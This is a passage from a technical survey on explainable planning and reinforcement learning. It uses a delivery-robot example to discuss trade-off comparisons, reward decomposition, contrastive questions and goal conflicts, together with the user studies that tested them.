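*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the clips with a breakdown of the expected reward by source. For the delivery robot, this would put the minutes, collisions and rooms next to each choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes summaries that replace the clips with landmarks, which are milestones that a program tries to reach.

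Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model write the summary. Their program recorded 50 runs of each policy, turned the observations and actions into sentences, and prompted the model to describe the patterns. Of 192 participants, 75.5 per cent thought the text was better than video highlights for understanding the agent's behaviour. But when participants had to identify which of three videos matched a summary, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video on any of the three questions. On one of them, people with the text were significantly more confident.

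Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. The language model had only a description of the task and a log of the agent's behaviour, so these reasons were guesses that a careful viewer might also make. Six experts judged most of the text's points correct, but all the experts who reviewed one summary rejected its claim that the agent frequently checks for walls.

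*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. The study explained a self-driving car's policy to 231 people as text, a decision tree or a short program. All three versions came from the same policy, so they were equally accurate. Participants rated text as more usable than the tree, but they predicted the car's next few actions better with the tree. A designer who only asks users which display they prefer could easily choose one that helps them less.

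### When the model is wrong

If someone has left boxes on route B and the model doesn't include them, every method so far will produce a precise but false projection. More simulated runs won't fix this, because each run leaves out the boxes, but checking whether the model still matches the building would help.

*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) describes such a check. The robot's designers list the assumptions behind its decision-making programs and write a small test for each, which uses sensor data to determine whether the assumption holds. Another program learns from past trials how the pattern of test results relates to success and failure. During a task, it uses the current results to estimate the robot's chance of success.

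The user sees a list of violated assumptions, the estimated chance of success, and what that estimate would be if a particular assumption changed. For the delivery robot, the screen might show that the corridor is not clear, that the chance of a delivery without a collision is 50 per cent, and that it would be 90 per cent if the corridor were clear, so the operator knows what to fix. The estimate can be right even when the planner's projection is wrong, because it is based on the recorded results of earlier trials.

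Cao and colleagues tried the method with a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks on a table, using 47 trials for training and 19 for testing. The estimate was higher for a case that ended in success than for one that ended in failure about 92 per cent of the time. The estimated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 8.6 percentage points on average. In one trial, the estimate was about 0.05 early on. According to the explanation, it would have been 0.75 if the robot could grip the blocks it had to place. A few steps later that assumption held, and the estimate rose to about 0.75.

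One trial that comes out as predicted is encouraging but doesn't show that the "what if" figures are reliable. The figures depend on correlations across a few dozen trials, and trials with blocks the robot can't grip may also tend to have other problems that fixing the grip wouldn't solve. The tests also cover only the assumptions designers thought of, so a wet floor would go unnoticed if nobody had written a test for it. Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them with users, and they acknowledge that they already knew what their abstract labels for the assumptions meant.

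### Explaining a change of plan

A projection can also fail because the robot changes its plan. Baier and colleagues list how to explain such changes as an open question.

The robot can seem to change its plan when it is still following the policy it had from the start, as when it finds the door on route B closed and goes around. The screen only has to show that the door is closed and that the trip will take 17 minutes. A user who had seen only "14 minutes via the door" would think that the robot had changed its plan, so it helps to show the main branches of a policy in advance.

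Suppose the robot detects boxes just after it sets off and raises its prediction for B from 0.1 expected collisions to 0.5. B's total rises from 18 to 26, above A's 24 and C's 22, so the planner switches to C. The user couldn't tell from a new line on the map whether the route changed because of new information or because somebody altered the weights. A useful explanation would mention the boxes, the old and new predictions for B, and the fact that the weights are the same. It would also include the new arrival time, since the user may be waiting for the parcel.

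The planner can find the cause of a decision by experiment. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier system, Debrief, that stored an agent's internal state during a mission. Afterwards, it retrieved the state behind a decision and varied parts of it to see which ones affected the decision. For the delivery robot, rerunning the planner without the boxes produces route B again, while changing the battery level makes no difference, so the boxes explain the switch. However, several observations may have changed at once, and undoing any one of them may not be enough to reverse the decision.

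There is little evidence from users on how to present projected outcomes. *Plover* (2026), a system for controlling language-model agents that operate a computer screen, lets people inspect and edit the agent's plan. In an early study with six people, one participant mistook the panel showing a newly proposed plan for a list of additions to the current plan, though the study was too small to show how common this problem is. Based on the study, *Plover* recommends short summaries of how a revised plan differs from the old one, with a structured explanation of the update rather than just labels on the changed steps.

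### Previews from language-model agents

Many programming tools based on language models now show a plan and wait for approval before they change anything. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a version for spreadsheets. The agent asks questions, then shows a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. If the user skips a question, the agent makes an assumption and states it in the plan. Each of 24 people did one task with the plan and another without it.

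People liked the plan, but only 10 of the 24 changed the first version. Although 14 praised being able to edit it directly, only two did so. When people used the plan mode, 37 per cent of the new requirements they expressed were answers to the agent's questions, and just 7 per cent came after they had seen a plan. With the plan, they did less correcting afterwards but took slightly longer overall, and the finished spreadsheets were similar to those made without it.

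One possible reason is that the questions had already settled most of the important points. Another is that a list of steps is a weak projection, because the reader has to imagine the spreadsheet the steps will produce. The study can't separate these explanations, and its tasks took only about ten minutes. Kumar and colleagues also let users run the first few steps and inspect the result, which avoids the need for a prediction, but only six people tried it. That option would be less attractive for a delivery robot, which could collide with something partway through a delivery.

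*Foresee* (2026) generates video previews of the results of a step in a procedure and the consequences of a mistake. Some users found the previews of mistakes helpful for checking their work. One didn't see how the preview related to their own problem and wanted to know what to change, such as a particular value. Interviewees said that errors in the videos hadn't stopped them from understanding the actions, but people may not notice every error in a video of something that hasn't happened yet.

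A single preview also leaves out the choices that led to it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent finds a real price, but it applies only to residents of the state, and some of the children live elsewhere. Checking the agent's steps wouldn't reveal the problem unless the teacher already knew that residence affected the price.

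Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose showing users the paths the agent didn't take, with the result of each. In an experiment with 48 people, an agent analysed data to answer a question that had several defensible analyses with different results. People who saw one extreme result moved their own estimates too far towards it. Those who also saw alternatives relied on it less and ended up closer to the middle of the possible results, though they found the task more demanding. Showing nine paths had little advantage over showing three. The results shown came from completed analyses rather than predictions. The researchers also deliberately chose an extreme result for the single-path display, so the benefit would probably be smaller when the agent's own choice is a typical one.

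## Explaining trade-offs between objectives

Some methods explain a planner's choice by comparing the chosen plan with an alternative, attribute by attribute. For the delivery robot, such a comparison shows the user how much worse route A, which is four minutes faster, would have been on other attributes.

### Alternatives worth comparing

Most alternatives to a plan are poor choices to compare it with. Suppose the building has a fourth route, D, which takes 12 minutes, with 0.6 expected collisions and two private rooms. A program could justify B by comparing it with D, which is two minutes faster. But A takes 10 minutes, with 0.5 expected collisions and the same two rooms, so nobody who cares about these three attributes would choose D. Comparing B with D would make B look better than it is.

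A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan beats it on one attribute without being worse on another. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, and D isn't. When every weight is above zero, the planner's best plan is Pareto-optimal, because any plan that was better on one attribute and no worse on the others would have a lower total. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore compare the planner's choice only with other Pareto-optimal plans, which someone with different priorities might reasonably prefer. There could be thousands of these plans for a large building, so their method picks at most one for each attribute.

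### Finding the alternatives

The method takes the attributes in turn and looks for a plan that improves on the chosen one. For travel time, the program adds a rule that the new route must take less than B's 14 minutes. It also cuts the weight on time almost to zero and leaves the other weights alone. Then it solves the task again:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \sum_{j \neq i} k_j J_j^{\pi} + k_i' J_i^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i^{\pi} \leq \theta_i$$

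Here $i$ is the attribute to improve, $\theta_i$ is the limit on it, and $k_i'$ is its reduced weight. The rule guarantees a faster route. Because time now has so little weight, the planner looks for the faster route that worsens the other attributes least. The small remaining weight makes the planner take the faster of two routes that are equal on everything else, so the result is still Pareto-optimal.

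For the delivery robot, the search for a faster route returns A. No route has fewer than 0.1 expected collisions, so the explanation is that B is already as safe as any route can be. The search for a route with fewer private rooms returns C.

The standard method for solving such a task with a limit can produce a policy that chooses actions at random. If the limit were 12 minutes, the robot could choose between A and B by coin toss, with an expected time of 12 minutes, 0.3 expected collisions and 1.5 expected rooms. This would meet the limit on average, but the policy is hard to draw on a map, and the robot makes this delivery only once. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude such policies by adding an on-off variable for each action in each state and allowing only one action per state to be on.

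The program also needs a minimum improvement to look for. Suppose another route takes 13 minutes, with 0.4 expected collisions and two private rooms. If any saving counts, the program returns this route instead of A because it has fewer expected collisions. The user then learns that, under the robot's objectives, saving one minute isn't worth 0.3 more expected collisions and another private room, which most people could have guessed.

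Demanding a large improvement has the opposite problem. If the new route had to save five minutes, even A would fail. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest treating the required improvement as a target. The program penalizes routes that miss the target but accepts any that are still faster than B, so it can return A, which misses by one minute. They leave open how to choose the target and the penalty.

### Stating what the planner gave up

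The comparisons for route B come out as follows. A plus sign in the columns for the total means that the alternative is worse.

| Attribute | Change from B to A | Effect on total | Change from B to C | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | −4 | −4 | +6 | +6 |
| Expected collisions | +0.4 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Private rooms | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| All three | | +6 | | +4 |

A program turns each comparison into a few sentences in the robot's first-person voice, using templates like those for stating projected outcomes. For route A, the text would be roughly: "I could save 4 minutes by taking route A. However, this would add 0.4 expected collisions and one private room. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions and intrusion."

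The first two sentences are projections. The third is a judgement that depends on the weights, but it doesn't state them. The comparisons with A and C give the user only the inequalities from earlier, which are consistent with a collision weight of either 6 or 600.

Users who know their own priorities may not need to know the robot's exact collision weight. Suppose a user's weights are 1 per minute, 5 per collision and 1 per private room. For this user, the extra collisions on A add a penalty of 2 and the extra room adds 1, for a total of 3, which is less than the 4 that A saves in time. The user can tell that B is the wrong route for them, even though the screen doesn't show that the robot's collision weight is 20.

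A short list of comparisons can still leave out the plan the user would like best. Suppose one more route takes 11 minutes, with 0.1 expected collisions, but crosses eight private rooms. By the robot's weights, this route is a worse way to save time than A, so the program shows A instead. A user who hardly minds private rooms and gives each a weight of 0.2 would score B at 16.2, A at 20.4, C at 22 and the unseen route at 14.6. This user would agree with both comparisons and approve B, although a better route exists.

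### An experiment with assigned preferences

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experimenters gave each participant a price in dollars for each unit of each attribute, such as $1 per second of travel. The participant then looked at maps of buildings, each showing a route proposed by a package-delivery robot, and judged whether that route was the best available at those prices. It was the best in half of the questions. In the other half, the planner had used different, randomly chosen weights.

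To check that participants could apply the prices, the experimenters asked them for the total cost of each proposed route and included one easy question. They excluded 7 of the 106 participants on this basis. The remaining 99 each answered three questions from a pool of 48, giving 297 answers in all. Everyone saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. That was all that 49 of them saw, while the other 50 also saw one to three comparisons with alternatives.

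With the comparisons, the odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3. Sukkerd and colleagues also describe their participants as 3.8 times "more likely" to be correct, which misreads this ratio, since a person who is right 44 per cent of the time can't become right 3.8 times as often.

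Percentages give a clearer picture, and the published statistical model makes it possible to calculate them:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = 0.75 + 1.34\,E - 1.01\,M$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. $E$ is 1 if the participant saw the comparisons, and $M$ is 1 if the robot's route did not suit the assigned preference. Otherwise each is 0. For an unsuitable route without comparisons, the right-hand side is $0.75 - 1.01 = -0.26$, so $p = 1/(1 + e^{0.26})$, or about 44 per cent.

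| Proposed route | Correct without comparisons | Correct with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Suited the preference | 68% | 89% |
| Did not suit the preference | 44% | 75% |

These are estimates for a typical participant and a typical question, so the raw shares of correct answers may differ a little. The model also assumes that the comparisons multiply the odds by the same factor for both kinds of route, and the data showed no significant departure from this.

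The 44 per cent result is worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, attributes it to a tendency to agree with the robot when there is no explanation. On the estimates above, people without comparisons approved 68 per cent of the suitable routes and 56 per cent of the unsuitable ones. An operator with those approval rates would provide little check on the planner. People with comparisons approved 89 per cent of the suitable routes and 25 per cent of the unsuitable ones.

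Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and the comparisons raised it by 0.42 on average. This increase is welcome only because accuracy rose too. Mistakes could not be identified from confidence ratings, because people were about as confident on unsuitable routes as on suitable ones but were wrong much more often on the unsuitable ones.

The main limit of the experiment is that participants were given someone else's preferences, including the exact dollar cost of a collision. Few people who approve real deliveries could put a number on that cost, and they might find it much harder to decide whether four minutes are worth 0.4 collisions.

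Neither group was shown the robot's weights alone. If they had been, participants could have compared the weights with their own prices in seconds and noticed any mismatch. They would still have had to find out whether the mismatch mattered, because different weights often lead to the same route. The experiment does not show whether the weights alone would have worked as well as the comparisons, or whether people would do better still with both.

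The study also can't separate the effect of showing participants the alternatives from the effect of the sentences about them. A participant could add up the price of the alternative, see that it was cheaper than the robot's route and answer "no" without thinking about the robot's reasons. A plain table of figures for the same alternatives might have helped just as much.

### Splitting the value of an action

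Reward decomposition makes a similar comparison for single actions. It suits programs that learn from rewards, which usually store only a total for each action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the program learn a separate number for each type of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

$Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of type $c$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A display can draw these numbers as bars, one for each type. To explain why the program prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, it shows the differences:

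$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Where the delivery robot's routes divide, comparing the turn towards B with the turn towards A gives the same −4, +8 and +2 as the table of comparisons. The bars already include the weights, unlike the comparisons in the experiment. A user can see that the planner counts the difference in collisions twice as much as the difference in time, but also needs the projections to know that the 8 stands for 0.4 collisions.

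How much the bars differ between routes matters more than how tall they are. If a designer adds a reward for getting closer to the office, as in the earlier example with 60 metres, every route gains a bar of 60. That bar would be the tallest on the screen, but it would not affect the choice because it is the same for all three routes.

Some programs have too many types of reward for a readable chart. One that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten. For these cases, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains only the reasons needed to justify the choice. The program adds up all the disadvantages of the chosen action, then adds up its advantages, starting with the largest, until their total exceeds that sum. B's only disadvantage is 4 for time, and its advantage of 8 for collisions is enough to exceed that, so the explanation leaves out the private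 rooms.

The program then looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of the selected advantages necessary. This example has one of each, so the explanation is that 8 for collisions outweighs 4 for time. The explanation is correct and easy to read, but like any shortened list of features, it may lead the user to predict the robot's next choice wrongly.

### Why the components can mislead

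The predicted components of a decomposed reward have to describe the same future. One popular learning method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, violates this requirement because it learns each component separately, as if the program will pursue only that type of reward from then on. In the delivery robot's lobby, before the routes divide, the method would predict a time cost of 10 based on route A, a collision cost of 2 based on route B or C, and a private-room cost of 0 based on route C. These add up to 12, but the best real route has a total cost of 18.

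Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a program in this way on a small grid with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster. It ended up one square below the treasure, walking into a wall until the game was over. The separate components showed why. Taking the treasure would end the game, while any other move left a chance to collect gold first. One component predicted reward from the gold and another from the treasure, so walking into the wall had a higher estimated value than stepping onto the treasure, even though the program never collected either.

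Another method, a decomposed version of the SARSA algorithm, has a subtler fault. During training, the program sometimes acts at random to explore, and the components include the results of those actions. After training, it stops exploring, but its predictions still account for mistakes it no longer makes.

The solution in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* is to find the best next action for the total reward first, and then to update every component as if the program takes that action:

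$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})$$

Each update moves $Q_c$ towards the value given by the second formula. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the components converge to the correct values for the best policy if the program stores its values in a table. They don't prove this for neural networks, though in the grid world a network trained this way came very close to the true values. A planner with an explicit model avoids the problem because it calculates every $J_i$ for the same policy.

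With sound components, engineers can discover what drives a program's choices. In a simulated moon landing, the designers added extra rewards for low speed and for being close to the landing pad, to speed up learning. Near the pad, where the danger of crashing should have mattered most, the program's choices depended almost entirely on these extra rewards. Someone watching the successful landings would have no reason to suspect this. The paper's case studies are aimed at engineers, and it includes no test with other users.

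### What people learned from reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a separate experiment with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. They watched a program play a simple war game in which a tank had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decisions. One group saw only the moves and the score. A second group also saw reward bars, and a third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the program's predictions. The fourth group saw both.

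At the end, the participants described how the program made its decisions, and researchers scored the descriptions against what the program did. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither ($F(1,59) = 8.37$, $p = 0.005$). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher on average than people who hadn't ($p = 0.012$). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant ($p = 0.086$).

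The bars seem to have taught people about the program's objective in particular. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the program was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Eight people noticed that the program predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues had trained the program with decomposed SARSA, so these predictions came from random attacks during training. The bars accurately showed the numbers the program used to choose its actions, but those numbers were poor projections of what it would do.

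Before each move, participants also predicted which object the tank would attack. The explanations didn't consistently improve these predictions. At three decisions, people given both kinds of explanation did worst and people given none did best. At two others, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that move, so the bars could help only if people applied what they learned from one decision to later ones. Accuracy didn't improve during the session in any group.

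*Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020), a longer account of the same experiment, describes one kind of situation that was an exception. When an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, many people expected the program to attack the tank. But the program ignored the tank if there was another enemy to attack, because destroying a fort was worth more points. People who had seen the bars predicted this better than people who hadn't, although most still got the hardest of these decisions wrong. The bars probably helped here because the choice depended on a trade-off between types of reward.

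This understanding took effort. People who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation ($p = 0.007$). People who saw both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### One action or the whole plan

Users may not notice that the value of a single action is calculated as if the agent returns to its usual policy straight afterwards. The figures of 24, 18 and 22 for the delivery robot's three turns are for a robot that can't turn back. If it can, and one step towards A and back takes a minute, its policy after turning towards A is to go back and take B. The value of turning towards A is then −19, which differs from the value of B only by the extra minute. An explanation of that single turn would leave out the collisions on A.

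Sukkerd and colleagues avoid this by comparing complete policies, so their method is better for someone who has to approve a route. Comparing single actions suits questions about one moment, such as why the robot went around instead of waiting at the closed door. It also takes much less computation, because the program already has the values and doesn't have to solve the task again.

Explaining a whole route one action at a time soon makes the explanation long. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tried to shorten it by explaining a robot's moves only at critical states, where the choice of action makes a substantial difference. They showed 100 people seven kinds of explanation for routes on a grid and asked how well they understood each. Ratings rose when explanations included a reason, such as that a move leads to the shortest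 route, but fell when they left out the less important moves.

The experimenters predicted that an explanation combining the reasons with selected moves would increase understanding. It did not, although people got through it faster than a full list of moves. Participants rated their own understanding, and the experimenters did not test it. The robot was also minimising only distance, so there was no conflict between attributes to explain.

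In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues combined reward bars with a summary of a whole policy. They ran one experiment with a simulated highway and 127 participants, and another with Pacman and 159. Participants judged which of two things a program prioritized, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Some watched clips of the program, while others saw still images with reward bars. The clips and images showed either important moments, chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, or a random sample.

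Reward bars improved accuracy in both experiments. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped people without the bars when they watched Pacman, but not when they watched highway driving, and it made no significant overall difference to people with the bars. It may have helped them when a program's rewards were close in value, as with a driving program that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified that program's priorities 55 per cent of the time with bars at important moments and 44 per cent with bars at random ones, compared with 18 and 26 per cent without bars. The first two figures are uncertain enough that the gap between them could be due to chance.

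The task suited reward bars very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. In Pacman, the researchers used the program's predicted values, along with its behaviour, to decide which answers were correct, and the bars display those same values. Their programs also learned with the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so they choose actions by adding up the components. The bars can therefore show a program's priorities correctly even when they are wrong about the rewards it will collect. The participants answered questions only about priorities, and they might have done much worse if asked what they expected to happen.

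In the highway experiment, people with reward bars were no more confident or satisfied than the others, even though they were more often right.

### Choosing among many trade-offs

These methods all start from one chosen plan, but other researchers start with the whole set of Pareto-optimal plans, or a large sample of plans, and help the user explore it. Garlan describes a method by Rebekka Wohlrab that sorts a robot's possible plans into groups, such as "the fast", "the balanced" and "the intrusiveness-avoidant", and uses statistics to find which attributes tend to rise and fall together. A decision tree then identifies the choices that separate the groups, such as whether the robot passes a particular spot. An operator could learn from this that most of the conflict between speed and privacy comes from one corridor, which they could not learn by comparing any two routes.

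Learning programs can also produce a set of policies, each with a different balance between objectives. According to *TREX* (2026), users usually choose a policy by looking at its total for each objective, and explanations for such policies are still scarce. The totals don't show where in a policy the trade-off happens. Two delivery robots could both average 14 minutes and 0.1 collisions, one by driving slowly everywhere and the other by driving fast through empty corridors and slowly past doors. *TREX* links the trade-offs to recurring patterns of behaviour like these, so that users can see how a policy achieves its totals.

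*ParetoChat* (2026) has users explore the options in conversation with a language model. In its worked example, a user wants a low cost and a short delivery time. They begin with a balanced option and ask what it would take to cut the time to about 30 minutes. The extra cost is more than they want to pay, so they look for something closer to the first option, find a better trade-off and save it. The system can also list the options the user has tried and why they kept or rejected each one.

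This user couldn't have written down their weights in advance, because they realized the faster delivery was too expensive only when they saw its price. That makes the example closer to everyday decisions than an experiment with assigned dollar values. Participants with assigned values use a comparison to check the planner's judgement, but this user is still forming their own, so the options that the program happens to show first could influence what they decide.

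## Explaining why a plan leaves out what the user wanted

So far, the program has chosen which alternatives to compare with the delivery robot's route, but users often have their own alternative in mind. Someone with an office on route B might ask why the robot comes through the room, and someone waiting for the parcel might ask why it doesn't take A. These are contrastive questions, which have the form "why this rather than that?" Researchers call the "that" the foil.

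### Turning a question into a constraint

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) answer such questions in five steps. The user asks a question, the program turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the planner's model, the planner solves the restricted task, and the program compares the new plan with the original. If the user asks why the robot crosses a private room, the constraint is that the robot crosses no private room. The planner then returns route C, with a total of 22 instead of 18, and the user learns that avoiding the room takes six more minutes.

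Formally, the constraint is a property $\phi$ that a plan either has or lacks. Adding it to the planning task $\Pi$ gives a restricted task $\Pi \times \phi$, and every plan for the restricted task is also a plan for $\Pi$. So the best plan under the constraint can't have a lower total than the best plan without it. If the new plan is better, the planner's first plan wasn't optimal, and Krarup and colleagues think the system should acknowledge this and point out which differences led to the improvement. If the new plan is worse, the system should explain how the differences raise the total. When objectives compete, neither plan may be better overall. The planner may also find no plan, because none exists or because it ran out of time or memory. In that case the system only reports the failure.

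Users often need to ask more than one question. Suppose the user asks why the robot doesn't enter the corridor on route A. The resulting constraint requires only that the robot enter the corridor, so the planner might send it one step in and back before following route B, for a total of 19. The user can then ask why the robot turns back. This adds a second constraint, and the planner returns route A, with a total of 24. The user can also go back to any earlier version of the task and ask something else. The process ends when the user accepts a plan or decides that they have a better one.

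The user and the planner don't have to agree about how the task works, but they need to use the same names for actions and objects. The comparison Krarup and colleagues built is also fairly basic. It highlights the actions that differ between the two plans, but users have to work out how those actions affect the total. For routes B and C, they would see two lists of turns. Listing the change in each attribute, as in the planner's own trade-off comparisons, would be more useful.

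### What people ask about plans

To find out what people ask, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people without a planning background three animated plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and planes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants rewatched each video until they ran out of questions. Of their 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions and 11 were "what" or "how" questions.

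The researchers sorted 151 of the questions into seven types, each with its own kind of constraint. The examples in this table are invented for the delivery robot.

| Example | Constraint on the new plan | Questions of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it cross the private room? | Leave out that action | 75 |
| Why does it turn towards B here and not towards A? | Take the other action at that point | 35 |
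| Why doesn't it use the lift? | Include that action | 17 |
| Why does it deliver the parcel before collecting the mail? | Reverse the order | 10 |
| Why does it cross the lobby outside the quiet hour? | Allow that action only within the hour | 6 |
| Why does it leave at noon and not after one? | Move that action to a later time | 6 |
| Why doesn't it pass the lecture hall between two and three? | Include that action within the period | 2 |

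Krarup and colleagues conclude that about 90 per cent of the questions were contrastive, but this depends on a generous definition that treats a plain "why did it do that?" as "why did it do that rather than not do it?" Only 35 questions, about a fifth, named another action the participant expected instead. The instructions for two of the videos also told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. This probably didn't matter much, since "why" questions were just as common for the video without that instruction (65 out of 67).

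When a question doesn't name its foil, the program has to guess it, and the guess can be wrong. Krarup and colleagues retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. A user who asks why the robot is going through the private room could mean "rather than around it" or "rather than waiting until the room is empty". The two meanings lead to different constraints and plans, so it would help if the program restated the question with the guessed foil before answering.

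### Goals that conflict

If the restricted task has no solution, the user needs to know why. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, studies tasks with more goals than any single plan can achieve. When a user asks why a plan doesn't achieve a goal Q, her method produces an answer of the form "To satisfy Q you have to forgo A", where A is one or more other goals.

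Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, define the two kinds of set used in these answers. Let $G$ be the set of all goals the user would like, and let $\tau(X)$ be the task in which a plan must achieve every goal in $X$. A set $C \subseteq G$ is a minimal conflict if $\tau(C)$ has no solution but $\tau(X)$ has one for every proper subset $X \subset C$. A set $R \subseteq G$ is a minimal correction if $\tau(G \setminus R)$ has a solution, but dropping only some of the goals in $R$ leaves the task unsolvable.

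Suppose the delivery robot's user has three soft goals: the parcel arrives within 12 minutes, the expected number of collisions on the trip is at most 0.2, and the robot crosses no private room.

| Route | Within 12 minutes | At most 0.2 expected collisions | No private room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |

Each goal can be achieved alone. Route C meets both the collision limit and the privacy goal, but no route meets the 12-minute limit along with either of them. There are therefore two minimal conflicts, one between speed and safety and one between speed and privacy. The user can resolve both by dropping the 12-minute limit and taking route C, or by dropping the other two goals and taking route A. In general, a minimal correction is a set of goals to drop that includes at least one goal from every conflict and would leave a conflict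 unresolved if any of them were kept.

If the planner has proposed B and the user asks why the parcel won't arrive within 12 minutes, the answer is that meeting that deadline would require giving up the collision limit. The answer doesn't mention private rooms because B already crosses one.

If the user asks why B crosses a private room, the answer by this method is that the robot could avoid the room without giving up any goal, because avoiding it conflicts with nothing that B achieves. That is true of the three goals, since B already misses the 12-minute limit and C only misses it by more. But the planner chose B because six extra minutes add more to the total than one private room does. Goal conflicts leave this out because they don't use weights. They suit Eifler's assumption that users find it hard to express their preferences as a formula, but they can mislead when the planner uses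 such a formula.

A user might also ask why two goals conflict. Eifler's method finds the smallest relaxation of the task's limits that resolves the conflict. In her example, scientists want a Mars rover to photograph an icy area and collect a rock sample. The rover can't do both with 8 units of energy, but it can with 9 if the scientists give up several other samples and images. For the delivery robot, extending the time limit from 12 to 14 minutes would resolve the conflict with safety, because B would then achieve both goals. The conflict with privacy would remain until the limit reached 20 minutes. The user can then see how close the goals were to being compatible, which a "yes" or "no" for each goal wouldn't show.

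### Testing answers about goal conflicts

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a web tool for exploring plans in this way. The user selects some goals as required, sees a plan, asks why it misses other goals, and tries a new selection. The test task had two trucks with limited fuel, five packages and 11 goals, including preferences such as using the same truck for two packages. The goals produced ten minimal conflicts.

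Six planning researchers from their own group tried the tool. Each goal was worth between 1 and 3 points, and participants had up to ten attempts to find a plan worth as many points as possible. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points and took 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three who couldn't, two averaged 8.5 points and used all ten attempts, and one gave up after five. With so few people, all of them familiar with the method, this is only a trial run of the tool, but it did reveal a practical problem. Almost everyone began with a set of goals that no plan could achieve, and the tool didn't yet let them ask why.

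A much larger experiment in Eifler's thesis had 100 online participants for each of three kinds of task. People who could see explanations were better at identifying trade-offs than people who couldn't.

Fouilhé and colleagues then asked whether discussing the conflicts with a language model helps. Their system uses GPT-4.1-mini, which identifies the type of question the user is asking and the goals it concerns, passes this to a conventional program, and puts the program's answer into words. The model doesn't search for plans or conflicts itself. It also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study often struggled to think of any.

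In the experiment, 131 people planned an afternoon for a family. The 19 possible goals, such as shopping and taking the children to a match, had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination. One group used the language model, while the other chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers from templates.

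| | Language model (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores differed by only 0.3 points, which was not significant and was too small to matter much in practice. People with the language model still rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Summaries of policies showed the same gap between how much people liked them and how much they benefited. People with the language model asked half as many questions but received more information, because a single question such as "can I add any other goals?" could trigger many queries to the program.

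In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher ($r = 0.33$, $p = 0.007$), but there was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that the conversations help people who use them. Another possible explanation is that more motivated people both asked more questions and planned better, although motivation should have had a similar effect in the template group.

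The researchers checked 100 of the questions and found that the language model had identified the type and goals correctly in 91. They didn't check whether its summaries of the answers were correct. There were 224 conflicts to choose from, so a fluent summary could easily omit the one that matters to the user.

### Finding the cause of a worse plan

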